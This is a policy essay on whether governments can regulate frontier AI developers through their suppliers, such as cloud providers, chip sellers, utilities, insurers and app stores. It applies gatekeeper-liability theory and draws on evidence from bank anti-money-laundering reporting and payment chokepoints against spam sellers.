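# Regulating Frontier AI Through Cloud Providers, Chip Sellers, Utilities, Insurers and App Stores

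## What does it mean to regulate frontier AI through the companies that supply it?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply to the most capable AI models and to the companies that train them, known as frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government can regulate a developer directly, or indirectly by placing duties on the firms it needs in order to build, run or sell a model. These firms are called infrastructure intermediaries, and five kinds are candidates for such duties: chip sellers, cloud providers (which rent out computing power), electric utilities, insurers and app stores. An intermediary might have to check who a customer is, report an unusually large order, or refuse a developer that has not met some condition. The developer then encounters the rule as a condition of doing business with that firm. How much the rule affects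 the developer depends on whether it can find another supplier or do the job itself. A supplier that the developer cannot easily replace is called a chokepoint.

### How a model gets made and sold

A frontier model starts with specialized chips. A few companies design them, and even fewer can manufacture them. The buyer installs thousands of them in a data center, a building with the cooling, wiring and network links to run them together. An electric utility usually supplies the power. Some developers own their data centers, while others rent from a cloud provider. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield observed in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that almost every start-up working on advanced AI had partnered with a large American technology company to get computing power.

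The developer uses the chips for training and inference. Training builds the model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. The two can look different from outside because inference needs constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training typically reads data stored on site.

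The computing power that goes into either job is called compute. Compute for a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, not their speed, though people often confuse the two. If 20,000 chips could each perform 10^15 operations per second and achieved 40 percent of that in practice, together they would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 FLOP in a little under five months. Lawmakers have used both totals as legal thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

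Once the model works, the developer sells access to it. Other companies' software can send it requests through a programming interface, and individuals can use it on a website or in an app. Phone users mostly get the app from an app store, which reviews it and can remove it. People who use the website do not go through the store. Insurers supply no physical input, but they may cover a developer's losses when something goes wrong, and a data center's lenders or a developer's corporate customers may require that insurance.

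### Conduct, behavior and access

A rule about frontier AI can govern the developer's conduct, such as whether it tests a model before release, reports accidents, and guards the weights against theft. It can govern the model's behavior, meaning what the model outputs and what it does when it operates software for someone. Or it can govern access, meaning who may use a model and who may get the means to train one.

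Testing a model, preventing its misuse and controlling who can use it are separate goals, and meeting one does not guarantee the others. A developer can run every test the law requires and still release a model that helps an intruder break into a network. A model with excellent safeguards can still reach users whom a government wants to keep out.

The distinction matters even more for suppliers, because a supplier may have strong control over one target and none over another. A chip seller can limit access by declining a sale, but an ordinary sale doesn't let it see what the buyer later tests. An app store can take an app off phones while the same model stays available on the web. An insurer can ask how a developer protects its weights before writing a policy, but it has no obvious way to control who uses the model. The question of whether suppliers can "regulate AI" is therefore too broad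 to answer usefully, and has to be asked about one supplier and one target at a time.

### What the direct rules already cover

The main direct regime is the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier laws up to June 2026. The provider of a model in either group must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover,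 whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), sets its threshold ten times higher. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every such developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send California summaries of the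 risks from their internal use of their models. Nearly all of these requirements concern developers' conduct, and the law sets no general standard for what a model may output.

New York's RAISE Act now follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives rulemaking and enforcement to the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which goes further than the other two by requiring outside evaluation.

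No federal statute has displaced these state laws. The Trump administration opposes them, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026, Roll Call reported on a bipartisan House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In December, after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) still described a federal standard as possible, with the patchwork of state laws in place (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

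The US government has nonetheless acted directly on a developer, using existing export control law. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could already do what the technique unlocked. It complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

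If Anthropic read the concern correctly, the government was worried about behavior but responded with a rule about access. The rule restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic judged that it could comply only by shutting everyone out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, therefore tells AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to assess their users' nationality. Any developer or supplier that has to enforce a rule about access needs to know who its customers are, because otherwise the safe course is to refuse more of them than the rule requires.

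### Why governments look to suppliers

None of the enacted frontier laws in CSIS's comparison places a duty on cloud providers or other suppliers of compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, in addition to placing duties on developers. According to CSIS, even the European legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered supply-chain duties of that kind. Interest in such duties has come more from researchers and from the officials who run export controls on chips.

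The case for regulating frontier AI through its suppliers rests largely on physical facts. Heim and colleagues point out that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of advanced chips in one place and a great deal of power. A seller can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas algorithms and datasets are easy to copy. Chips can also be counted, and very few firms make them. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield would use that scarcity as leverage and let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if it submits to oversight.

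Suppliers also already keep relevant records. A data center operator knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and at what times, and Heim and colleagues would build customer checks for large cloud users on such data. Outsiders know little about how much compute a developer uses to train a model. Whether a model crosses the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP threshold depends on a figure that the developer holds. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and those are estimates. A data center operator's records of chips and hours would give a regulator something to check the developer's figure against.

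Speed seems a weaker argument than the others for regulating through suppliers. A supplier can stop serving a customer without waiting for a legislature, whereas New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the amended law takes effect eighteen months later. But the order to Anthropic went straight to the developer and still took effect within hours, because the government already claimed the legal power to issue it. A new duty on cloud providers would have to go through the same slow process as a new duty on developers.

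The small number of suppliers is also a weak reason to regulate through them, since frontier developers are few as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States. A regulator that can write to ten developers gains little from being able to write to three chip designers instead. Regulating through suppliers has to offer some other advantage, such as evidence that the developer does not control, or leverage over a developer that the regulator cannot find or reach.

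### The case for regulating the developer itself

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best case for regulating the developer directly. They argue against regulation triggered by a model's properties or uses and say little about suppliers, but much of their argument also applies to regulating through suppliers. They argue that some of the gravest risks do not come from any feature of a model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such things. It might use a powerful model inside the company, say to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends on what other systems and staff the model works with. Rules about models would not address most of these risks. A utility or chip seller would not notice them either, and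 a cloud provider would see little more than a customer using a lot of chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize compute as a measure of danger, which matters here because compute is what chip sellers and cloud providers can best observe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it works on a question, so part of its ability comes from inference rather than training. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Total training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and has to restart. Heim and colleagues concede that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP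 to train. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialized model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and supervise its activities as a whole, roughly as financial regulators supervise a bank. A regulator with that mandate could ask about staff vetting, security and internal use, and put its questions to the people who know the answers. This looks like the better starting point for a known domestic developer. It would also avoid some of the side effects of regulating through compute that Heim and colleagues themselves describe, namely leaks of customers' private data and a great deal of power for whoever controls the chips.

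Regulating AI developers directly works less well when the regulator has no authority over a developer or does not know it exists. A law that covers developers above a spending threshold does not constrain a foreign lab that ignores it or a domestic lab that hides its spending. Either lab may still have to buy chips, rent a data center or draw power from a supplier the regulator has authority over.

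## When does it work to make a third party enforce a rule?

Lawyers debated this question long before frontier AI existed, mostly in relation to accountants, banks and law firms. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people who might have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor gained most from it. Kraakman called one version of this gatekeeper liability, a penalty on a private party that could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, but cooperated anyway. For example, an accountant can stop a company from selling shares to the public by refusing to sign its false accounts. A penalty for signing gives the accountant a reason to refuse even when the client pays well.

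### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman proposed four conditions for this kind of liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies.

A gatekeeper duty costs money and falls on someone who has done nothing wrong, so it makes sense only where misconduct is serious and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it. Penalties can fail because nobody can find the wrongdoer, because the wrongdoer is outside the regulator's jurisdiction, or because the wrongdoer cannot pay. A company worth $1 billion has little more to fear from a $50 billion fine than from a $1 billion one. The large American AI developers are few, easy to find and rich, so an ordinary fine seems good enough for most of their possible violations. Penalties are less likely to be enough when a developer is abroad or in hiding, or when an accident could cause damages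 greater than everything the developer owns.

The gatekeeper must also lack enough reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) mentions banks that inspect land they hold as collateral, because a borrower who releases hazardous chemicals there lowers the collateral's value. A law ordering those inspections might add little but paperwork. A cloud provider has a similar reason to check that a customer can pay, but much less reason to ask whether a paying customer has tested its model for dangerous abilities.

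Reliability is probably the hardest condition for AI suppliers to meet. Kraakman wanted gatekeepers who can and will prevent misconduct "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A company whose auditor refuses to approve a fraudulent deal can try another auditor. Unless the law makes the first auditor disclose its findings, the second has to uncover the fraud for itself. Sometimes the wrongdoer doesn't need a gatekeeper at all. Zittrain describes how the file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software because newer versions often had no central company or website to shut down.

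Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted burdens on innocent third parties, such as the friction new checks create with honest customers. The cost depends heavily on what the gatekeeper has to do. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away for a simple reason, from "chaperones", who know a client well enough to monitor and influence complicated behavior, and "whistleblowers", who alert the authorities. A chip seller can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply by checking a buyer's name against a list. To act as a chaperone, it would need to follow the buyer's work for years and understand it.

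A badly drafted rule can discourage a gatekeeper from looking for violations. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. In the first, the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter it carried because the court considered it a passive distributor. Its competitor Prodigy screened messages to keep its service family-friendly, so a New York court treated it as a publisher, with more responsibility for what users wrote. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress later overrode the decision, but a cloud provider would have a similar incentive not to look if the law penalized it only for violations it knew about or had reason to know about.

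### What a regulator gets from an intermediary

Kraakman's gatekeeper has only the power to refuse. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes a wider role. In the usual model of regulation, a regulator makes rules for a target, which in AI would be the developer. The paper adds an intermediary between them. The intermediary might explain the rule to the target, monitor compliance, punish violations, or tell the regulator that the rule is unworkable and how to fix it.

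Abbott and colleagues think regulators turn to intermediaries mainly for the capacity to work in the field (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. AI suppliers plausibly offer the first two. A data center operator is already in the building and understands the machines. Independence is much more doubtful, because the developer pays the supplier. Private factory auditors have the same problem, and accredited auditors certified a factory in Karachi not long before its 2012 fire.

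Their model also widens the idea of capture, in which a company comes to dominate the agency that is supposed to regulate it. A developer could capture its supplier instead of the agency. If it can choose among several suppliers, it needs only one that will enforce the rule leniently. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a follow-up by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that it matters how an intermediary is selected and by whom. Developers generally choose their own cloud providers and insurers, so a regulator that relies on these firms starts with enforcers that the developers picked.

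### Large firms as inspectors

An accountant is in a weak position against a big client. Van Loo argues that regulators have found stronger enforcers among the largest companies in the economy. American agencies have directed firms such as Facebook, American Express, BP and Pfizer, which Van Loo calls enforcer-firms, to police the businesses they deal with. An enforcer-firm's contracts must give it the right to inspect the other business, and it must pressure or punish that business when it finds a violation. For instance, a 2015 consent decree following the Deepwater Horizon oil spill requires BP to audit offshore platform operators for environmental compliance.

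The enforcer-firm's main sanction is to stop doing business with the violator. When the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an auditor to certify its privacy practices, Facebook could have responded to a bad report by changing auditors, whereas an app developer that Facebook cuts off has far fewer options. The enforcer-firm also learns a lot about its partners through ordinary business, and it often has more staff than the regulator. Goldman Sachs had about 950 people in compliance by 2016, while the federal consumer finance agency had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Van Loo thinks this advantage is greatest for conduct related to the firm's own dealings with the partner. On that view, a cloud provider would be better placed to check how a customer uses the provider's servers than how the customer vets its staff.

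Making a third party enforce a rule sometimes fails. Facebook told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 about an apparently extensive program of questionnaires and security audits for outside companies. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, still got into millions of users' accounts, and in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook needed to make sure developers protected people's information. Van Loo also warns of "cosmetic" monitoring. In one lawsuit, the FTC found that a health care company had emailed reprimands to a telemarketer and then reassured the telemarketer that it sent them "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". When several firms deal with the same partner, each may also leave the inspecting to the others.

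Two of Van Loo's reservations seem especially relevant to AI. First, an enforcer's threat to stop doing business with a firm is less effective when that firm has many other customers or suppliers, or is about as powerful as the enforcer. Second, inspection can expose trade secrets to a competitor. Van Loo notes that Amazon has a reputation for studying outside businesses it hires and then taking their work in-house. A developer would have good reason to hide its methods from a cloud provider that trains its own models.

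An AI developer's suppliers fall somewhere between the accountant and Facebook. A cloud provider earns fees from the company it would police, as the accountant does, but like Facebook it may control something that company cannot easily get elsewhere. If the developer has offers from three other providers, the cloud provider's position is close to the accountant's.

### The case for direct liability

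In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) is skeptical of gatekeeper liability because the law can already penalize the company that does wrong and the individuals responsible. Adding gatekeeper liability is worthwhile only if the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and Tuch thinks this is close to impossible to prove to policymakers who are wary of new liability. Gatekeepers also depend on their clients for income, and they may put their effort into escaping blame instead of preventing the wrong. When several gatekeepers work on one transaction, their duties can overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

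Van Loo has little evidence with which to answer Tuch. Van Loo concedes that nobody has tested how well the largest firms regulate others, whereas research has found that government inspections improve compliance. In one study, more frequent inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency cut factories' pollution by about 3 percent. Van Loo replies that legislatures may never fund enough inspectors to watch thousands of small firms, so the alternative to an imperfect private enforcer may be no direct oversight at all. This argument is persuasive for app developers or call centers, but much less so for the handful of American frontier developers, which a modest agency could inspect itself.

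Tuch is more favorable to a duty to report. The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed in 2016 that gatekeepers be required to report any suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, as banks are under rules against money laundering, and receive immunity in return. The gatekeeper would not have to stop the deal, and because suspicion alone would trigger the duty, it would have less to gain by ignoring warning signs. Tuch sees a problem with the immunity. If it is narrow, a bank that reports a suspicious share offering must still investigate the offering thoroughly, and its report may count as proof that it saw warning signs. Broad immunity would let the bank stop investigating once it had reported.

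Tuch supports the proposal anyway, and would encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information, because they may not suspect anything until they compare what they know. A secret training run could go unnoticed in a similar way, because the chip order, the power connection and the data center lease might each look ordinary to the firm that handles it.

### Why a supplier refuses the wrong customers

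A supplier under threat of a penalty has to decide which customers to keep. Let p be the chance that a customer commits a violation for which the supplier is answerable, L the penalty the supplier would then pay, and m its profit from the customer. A supplier that cares only about money refuses the customer when

p × L > m.

Society has more to weigh. If H is the harm a violation would do and v is the value that other people get from the customer's work, society should want a refusal only when

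p × H > m + v.

A supplier that faces penalties for its customers' violations may turn away customers it should serve. Suppose a start-up has a 5 percent chance of a violation, the supplier's penalty would be $50 million, and its profit from the start-up would be $2 million. The supplier refuses because the expected penalty is $2.5 million. But if a violation would do $100 million of harm and the start-up's work is worth $40 million to others, refusing prevents only $5 million of expected harm and loses $42 million, including the supplier's profit.

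Making the supplier pay for the full harm would make this worse. Facing a $100 million penalty, the supplier would refuse anyone whose chance of a violation exceeded 2 percent, while the right cutoff in this example is 42 percent, because it would bear all of the harm and receive only a small part of the benefit. The two cutoffs would match if the penalty were m × H / (m + v), or about $4.8 million. To calculate that, a regulator would need to know what the customer's work was worth to everyone else, and the answer would differ for each customer. Zittrain cites a related argument by Assaf Hamdani, who warned in 2002 that holding online intermediaries liable regardless of fault would deter too much.

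Now suppose the customer is a frontier developer that brings the supplier $10 billion of profit. A $50 million penalty will never make the supplier refuse service, even if a violation is certain. That is the right result if a violation would do $100 million of damage, but not if the possible harm is catastrophic. If a violation would do $1 trillion of damage and the developer's work is worth $30 billion to others, a 5 percent chance of a violation means $50 billion of expected harm, while refusing would lose $40 billion, including the supplier's profit. Society should then want the supplier to refuse, but the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to make it do so. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the rate in the EU's AI Act, would come to $15 billion for a supplier with $500 billion in annual sales. That supplier would keep the developer unless it thought the chance of a violation was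 above about two in three. A supplier that owned a stake in the developer would be even more reluctant to refuse.

So a single penalty can lead suppliers to refuse harmless small customers but keep serving the largest developers, the main targets of frontier rules. The incentive to refuse is weaker than these figures suggest, because the supplier pays only if the authorities discover the violation. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a refused customer will sign with a competitor, in which case the refusal ends the supplier's exposure but prevents no harm.

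### False alarms

The supplier also has to estimate p, and violators are usually rare. Suppose 5 of a supplier's 10,000 customers are violators, and its screening test catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. On average the test flags 4.75 violators and about 200 honest customers, so about 2 percent of the roughly 205 flagged customers are violators. Banks that must report suspicious transactions have the same problem on a much larger scale.

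How a supplier responds to a flag depends on how much the customer is worth to it. A flagged customer has a 2.3 percent chance of being a violator, compared with 0.05 percent before the flag. With a $50 million penalty, keeping that customer has an expected cost of about $1.16 million, so the supplier would drop any flagged customer that earns it less. If all the flagged customers fell below that amount, it would drop 200 honest customers to remove four or five violators. It could instead investigate each flag. If each investigation cost, say, $20,000, it would spend about $860,000 for every violator it found.

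A more accurate test that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of honest customers would raise about 15 flags, and a third of them would be right. Narrowing the search helps even more. Suppose all 5 violators were among the supplier's 50 largest customers and it screened only those. The original test would raise fewer than six flags on average, and more than 80 percent of them would be right. Frontier training suits this approach because few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at once. But a violator who knows about the size cutoff can split its work among several accounts to stay below it.

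### Four tests for a supplier

Whether a given supplier can enforce a given rule on a developer comes down to four questions:

1. **Can it observe the violation?** It has to see the violation itself, or a sign of it that doesn't bury the supplier in false alarms. Heavy chip use is good evidence of a large training run. It is no evidence that the developer skipped a safety test.
2. **Can it set a condition?** The supplier needs a contract term that the developer must meet, and a way to check it. This is easier in a continuing relationship than in a single sale.
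3. **Will it refuse service?** The likely penalty has to outweigh the profit from the customer, or the government has to order the refusal outright.
4. **Can the developer replace it?** The developer might use a competitor, a foreign supplier or its own facilities. The time this takes matters too, since a delay of two years may be worth having even if the developer escapes in the end.

A supplier that fails one of these tests may still be useful in a smaller role. If it cannot observe violations, it can still refuse to serve a developer the regulator names, though this works only if the developer has no other supplier to turn to. If it would never give up a $10 billion customer, it can still report what that customer does, although a customer that can switch easily may move to a supplier with no duty to report.

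## What does the record of banks and payment companies show?

For more than fifty years, American banks have had to monitor their customers for the government, mainly to hinder money laundering (disguising criminal income as legitimate income). Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard do related work through their contracts with banks. Researchers and auditors have measured some of the results, so finance offers better evidence about enforcement through third parties than theoretical arguments do.

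### What a bank has to do

The American rules rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, whose originally stated purpose was to produce records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations" (quoted in FinCEN, 2016). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury office that runs the system. The Treasury has required reports of cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972. A general duty to report suspicious activity followed in the 1990s, and formal identity checks were added after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law now also aims to prevent money laundering, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

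A bank must first establish who a new customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently excused American companies from reporting their owners to the government, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains. The American Bankers Association puts the number of exempt businesses at 33 million. Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but they have no up-to-date federal register to check a shell company's answer against.

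Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Software compares transactions with what the bank expects from that kind of customer and raises alerts for staff to review. If the staff find grounds for suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and federal law protects it from civil suits for filing one, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for bank examiners.

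The bank can then refuse further business or close the account. Filing a suspicious activity report doesn't oblige it to do either, so closing an account is usually a business decision. Sanctions rules are stricter. A bank that finds a customer on a sanctions list generally has to freeze the money or reject the payment.

Banks also answer questions from the government about particular people. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN relayed 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions and got back 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). This is much easier than detecting crime, since the bank only has to search its records for a name. Banks are also allowed to share suspicions with one another, as Tuch hoped gatekeepers would, but only about 1.4 percent of that year's suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing.

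Laundered money crosses borders, so the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common standards. Its forty recommendations cover the same steps of identification, monitoring and reporting. The task force cannot fine anyone, but assessors from other countries review each country's laws and results, and the task force publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from a listed country as riskier, which gives its government a reason to fix the weaknesses.

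### Millions of reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a count of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. Thomson Reuters notes that continuing and amended filings add about 20 percent to the official count, which could explain most of the difference.

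Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use. The most direct figure comes from the banking industry. In a survey of banks' work in 2017, the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* counted about 16 million alerts, which led to some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. This figure understates use, because investigators can read reports in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. For cash reports, GAO auditors could check the database itself, and they found that agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

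FinCEN instead measures how many investigations involved a filing. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases opened by the tax agency's criminal investigators had a main suspect who appeared in at least one. This is limited evidence of the filings' value, because two-thirds of the cases had a suspect with a cash report, and any business that handles a lot of cash generates those. The share of cases that began with a filing, 11.7 percent, is a better measure of what the filings add.

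FinCEN also surveyed users of its database, and 91 percent called the information valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that people who get free information will naturally say they like it. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes a study in which auditors found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so better evidence is scarce.

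These figures are compatible. Investigators ignore most reports, but a large minority of their cases use at least one, often one that a bank filed before anyone suspected the customer of a crime. The reports seem to be more useful as records to search later than as warnings. A cloud provider's records of who rented which chips might likewise help most after an incident, when investigators know whom to look for.

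### What the reports cost and what they catch

The banks in the 2017 survey employed more than 14,000 people on this work and on sanctions, and spent about $2.4 billion. The Bank Policy Institute has also estimated that a bank spends an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Last year's 4.8 million reports would have occupied about 50,000 full-time workers by the institute's estimate and fewer than 5,000 by FinCEN's. Government auditors who studied 11 institutions attributed 29 percent of compliance costs to identity checks and 28 percent to reporting, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

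Estimates of how much illicit money the system stops are even rougher. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime pooled earlier estimates of criminal income and concluded that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized well under 1 percent of this, probably about 0.2 percent. Nobody can observe total criminal income, and seizure records are incomplete, so the figure supports little more than that most of the money gets through. It also leaves out any crime that the rules deter.

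Banks do far better when someone tells them which transfers to look at. Victims of online fraud or their banks can report particular transfers to a FinCEN program that works to recover the stolen money. They reported $362.6 million in fiscal year 2025, and foreign partners froze half of it. Victims had recovered $95.5 million of that by the end of the year.

Banks file so many reports partly because they risk little by filing a needless one but can be penalized for missing one. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* fitted a trend line to banks' filings from before the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which did not directly widen what banks had to report. The trend predicted about 600,000 filings in 2014, but banks made 927,000. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress from the industry's side, blamed examiners, who he said were not allowed to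 know which reports had helped the police and so graded banks on what they could count, such as alerts, filings and compliance staff.

The Treasury now largely agrees. Under Secretary John Hurley complained in September 2025 that the system wastes time and often overwhelms law enforcement with unhelpful reports, according to Orrick's *Treasury's Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025). In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to judge banks' programs on their effectiveness instead of technical compliance.

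The cash reports have a different problem. Their $10,000 threshold hasn't changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that such a threshold would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports every year since 2014. A legal threshold in FLOP could become outdated in the same way, because more ordinary training runs would exceed it as computing gets cheaper.

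### Closing the spammers' accounts

The best evidence that a payment chokepoint can work comes from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They wanted to know which supplier a spam business would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, picked out the sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. Most spammers were advertisers working on commission. The shops belonged to a few dozen "affiliate programs", which also took the customers' payments.

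The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases and found that 13 banks had received the payments. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. To calculate that figure, the researchers weighted each program by its volume of spam, because they could not see its sales, and assumed that a program used the same bank for all its sites. Their test purchases supported the assumption with two exceptions.

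The banks were a chokepoint because they were slow to replace as well as few. Other suppliers were also concentrated, and a single registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the spammers' domain names. But a new name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies were willing to host a website. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky merchants.

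A natural experiment began in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and brand owners began to file complaints in large numbers. A brand owner would buy something from a site, and the card network would use the payment record to identify the merchant's bank. The bank could contest the complaint, but if it neither did so nor stopped the sales, it faced rising fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). It could eventually lose the right to serve any card merchants.

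McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs through this campaign. They attempted 676 orders over about two years, and 429 went through, using 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints and found that the merchant account almost always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then compared what happened to their next order from the same program after a complaint with what happened when an account had gone out of use without one.

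| Next order from the same program | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Paid through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful order | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove programs away from their banks but did much less to stop sales. The share of programs with no further successful order hardly differed between those with complaints and those without. Among software sellers, however, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints had no later sale, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among pharmacies, complaints made no visible difference to whether sales continued.

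McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software maker complained about every program that sold its products and targeted each new account as it opened, so banks had no reason to take these programs as clients. Programs told their advertisers that they were closing, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all of them had closed. These statements are stronger evidence than the 16 accounts, because the researchers did not choose at random which accounts drew complaints. Some sellers had also learned to recognize test buyers, so a refused order did not always mean that a program had lost its bank.

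Even the programs that survived lost money. Banks typically held back about 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a merchant who lost an account could forfeit that money, which was often more than $1 million. Some pharmacies began to demand identity documents from customers to keep out investigators, and one advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of orders then went through.

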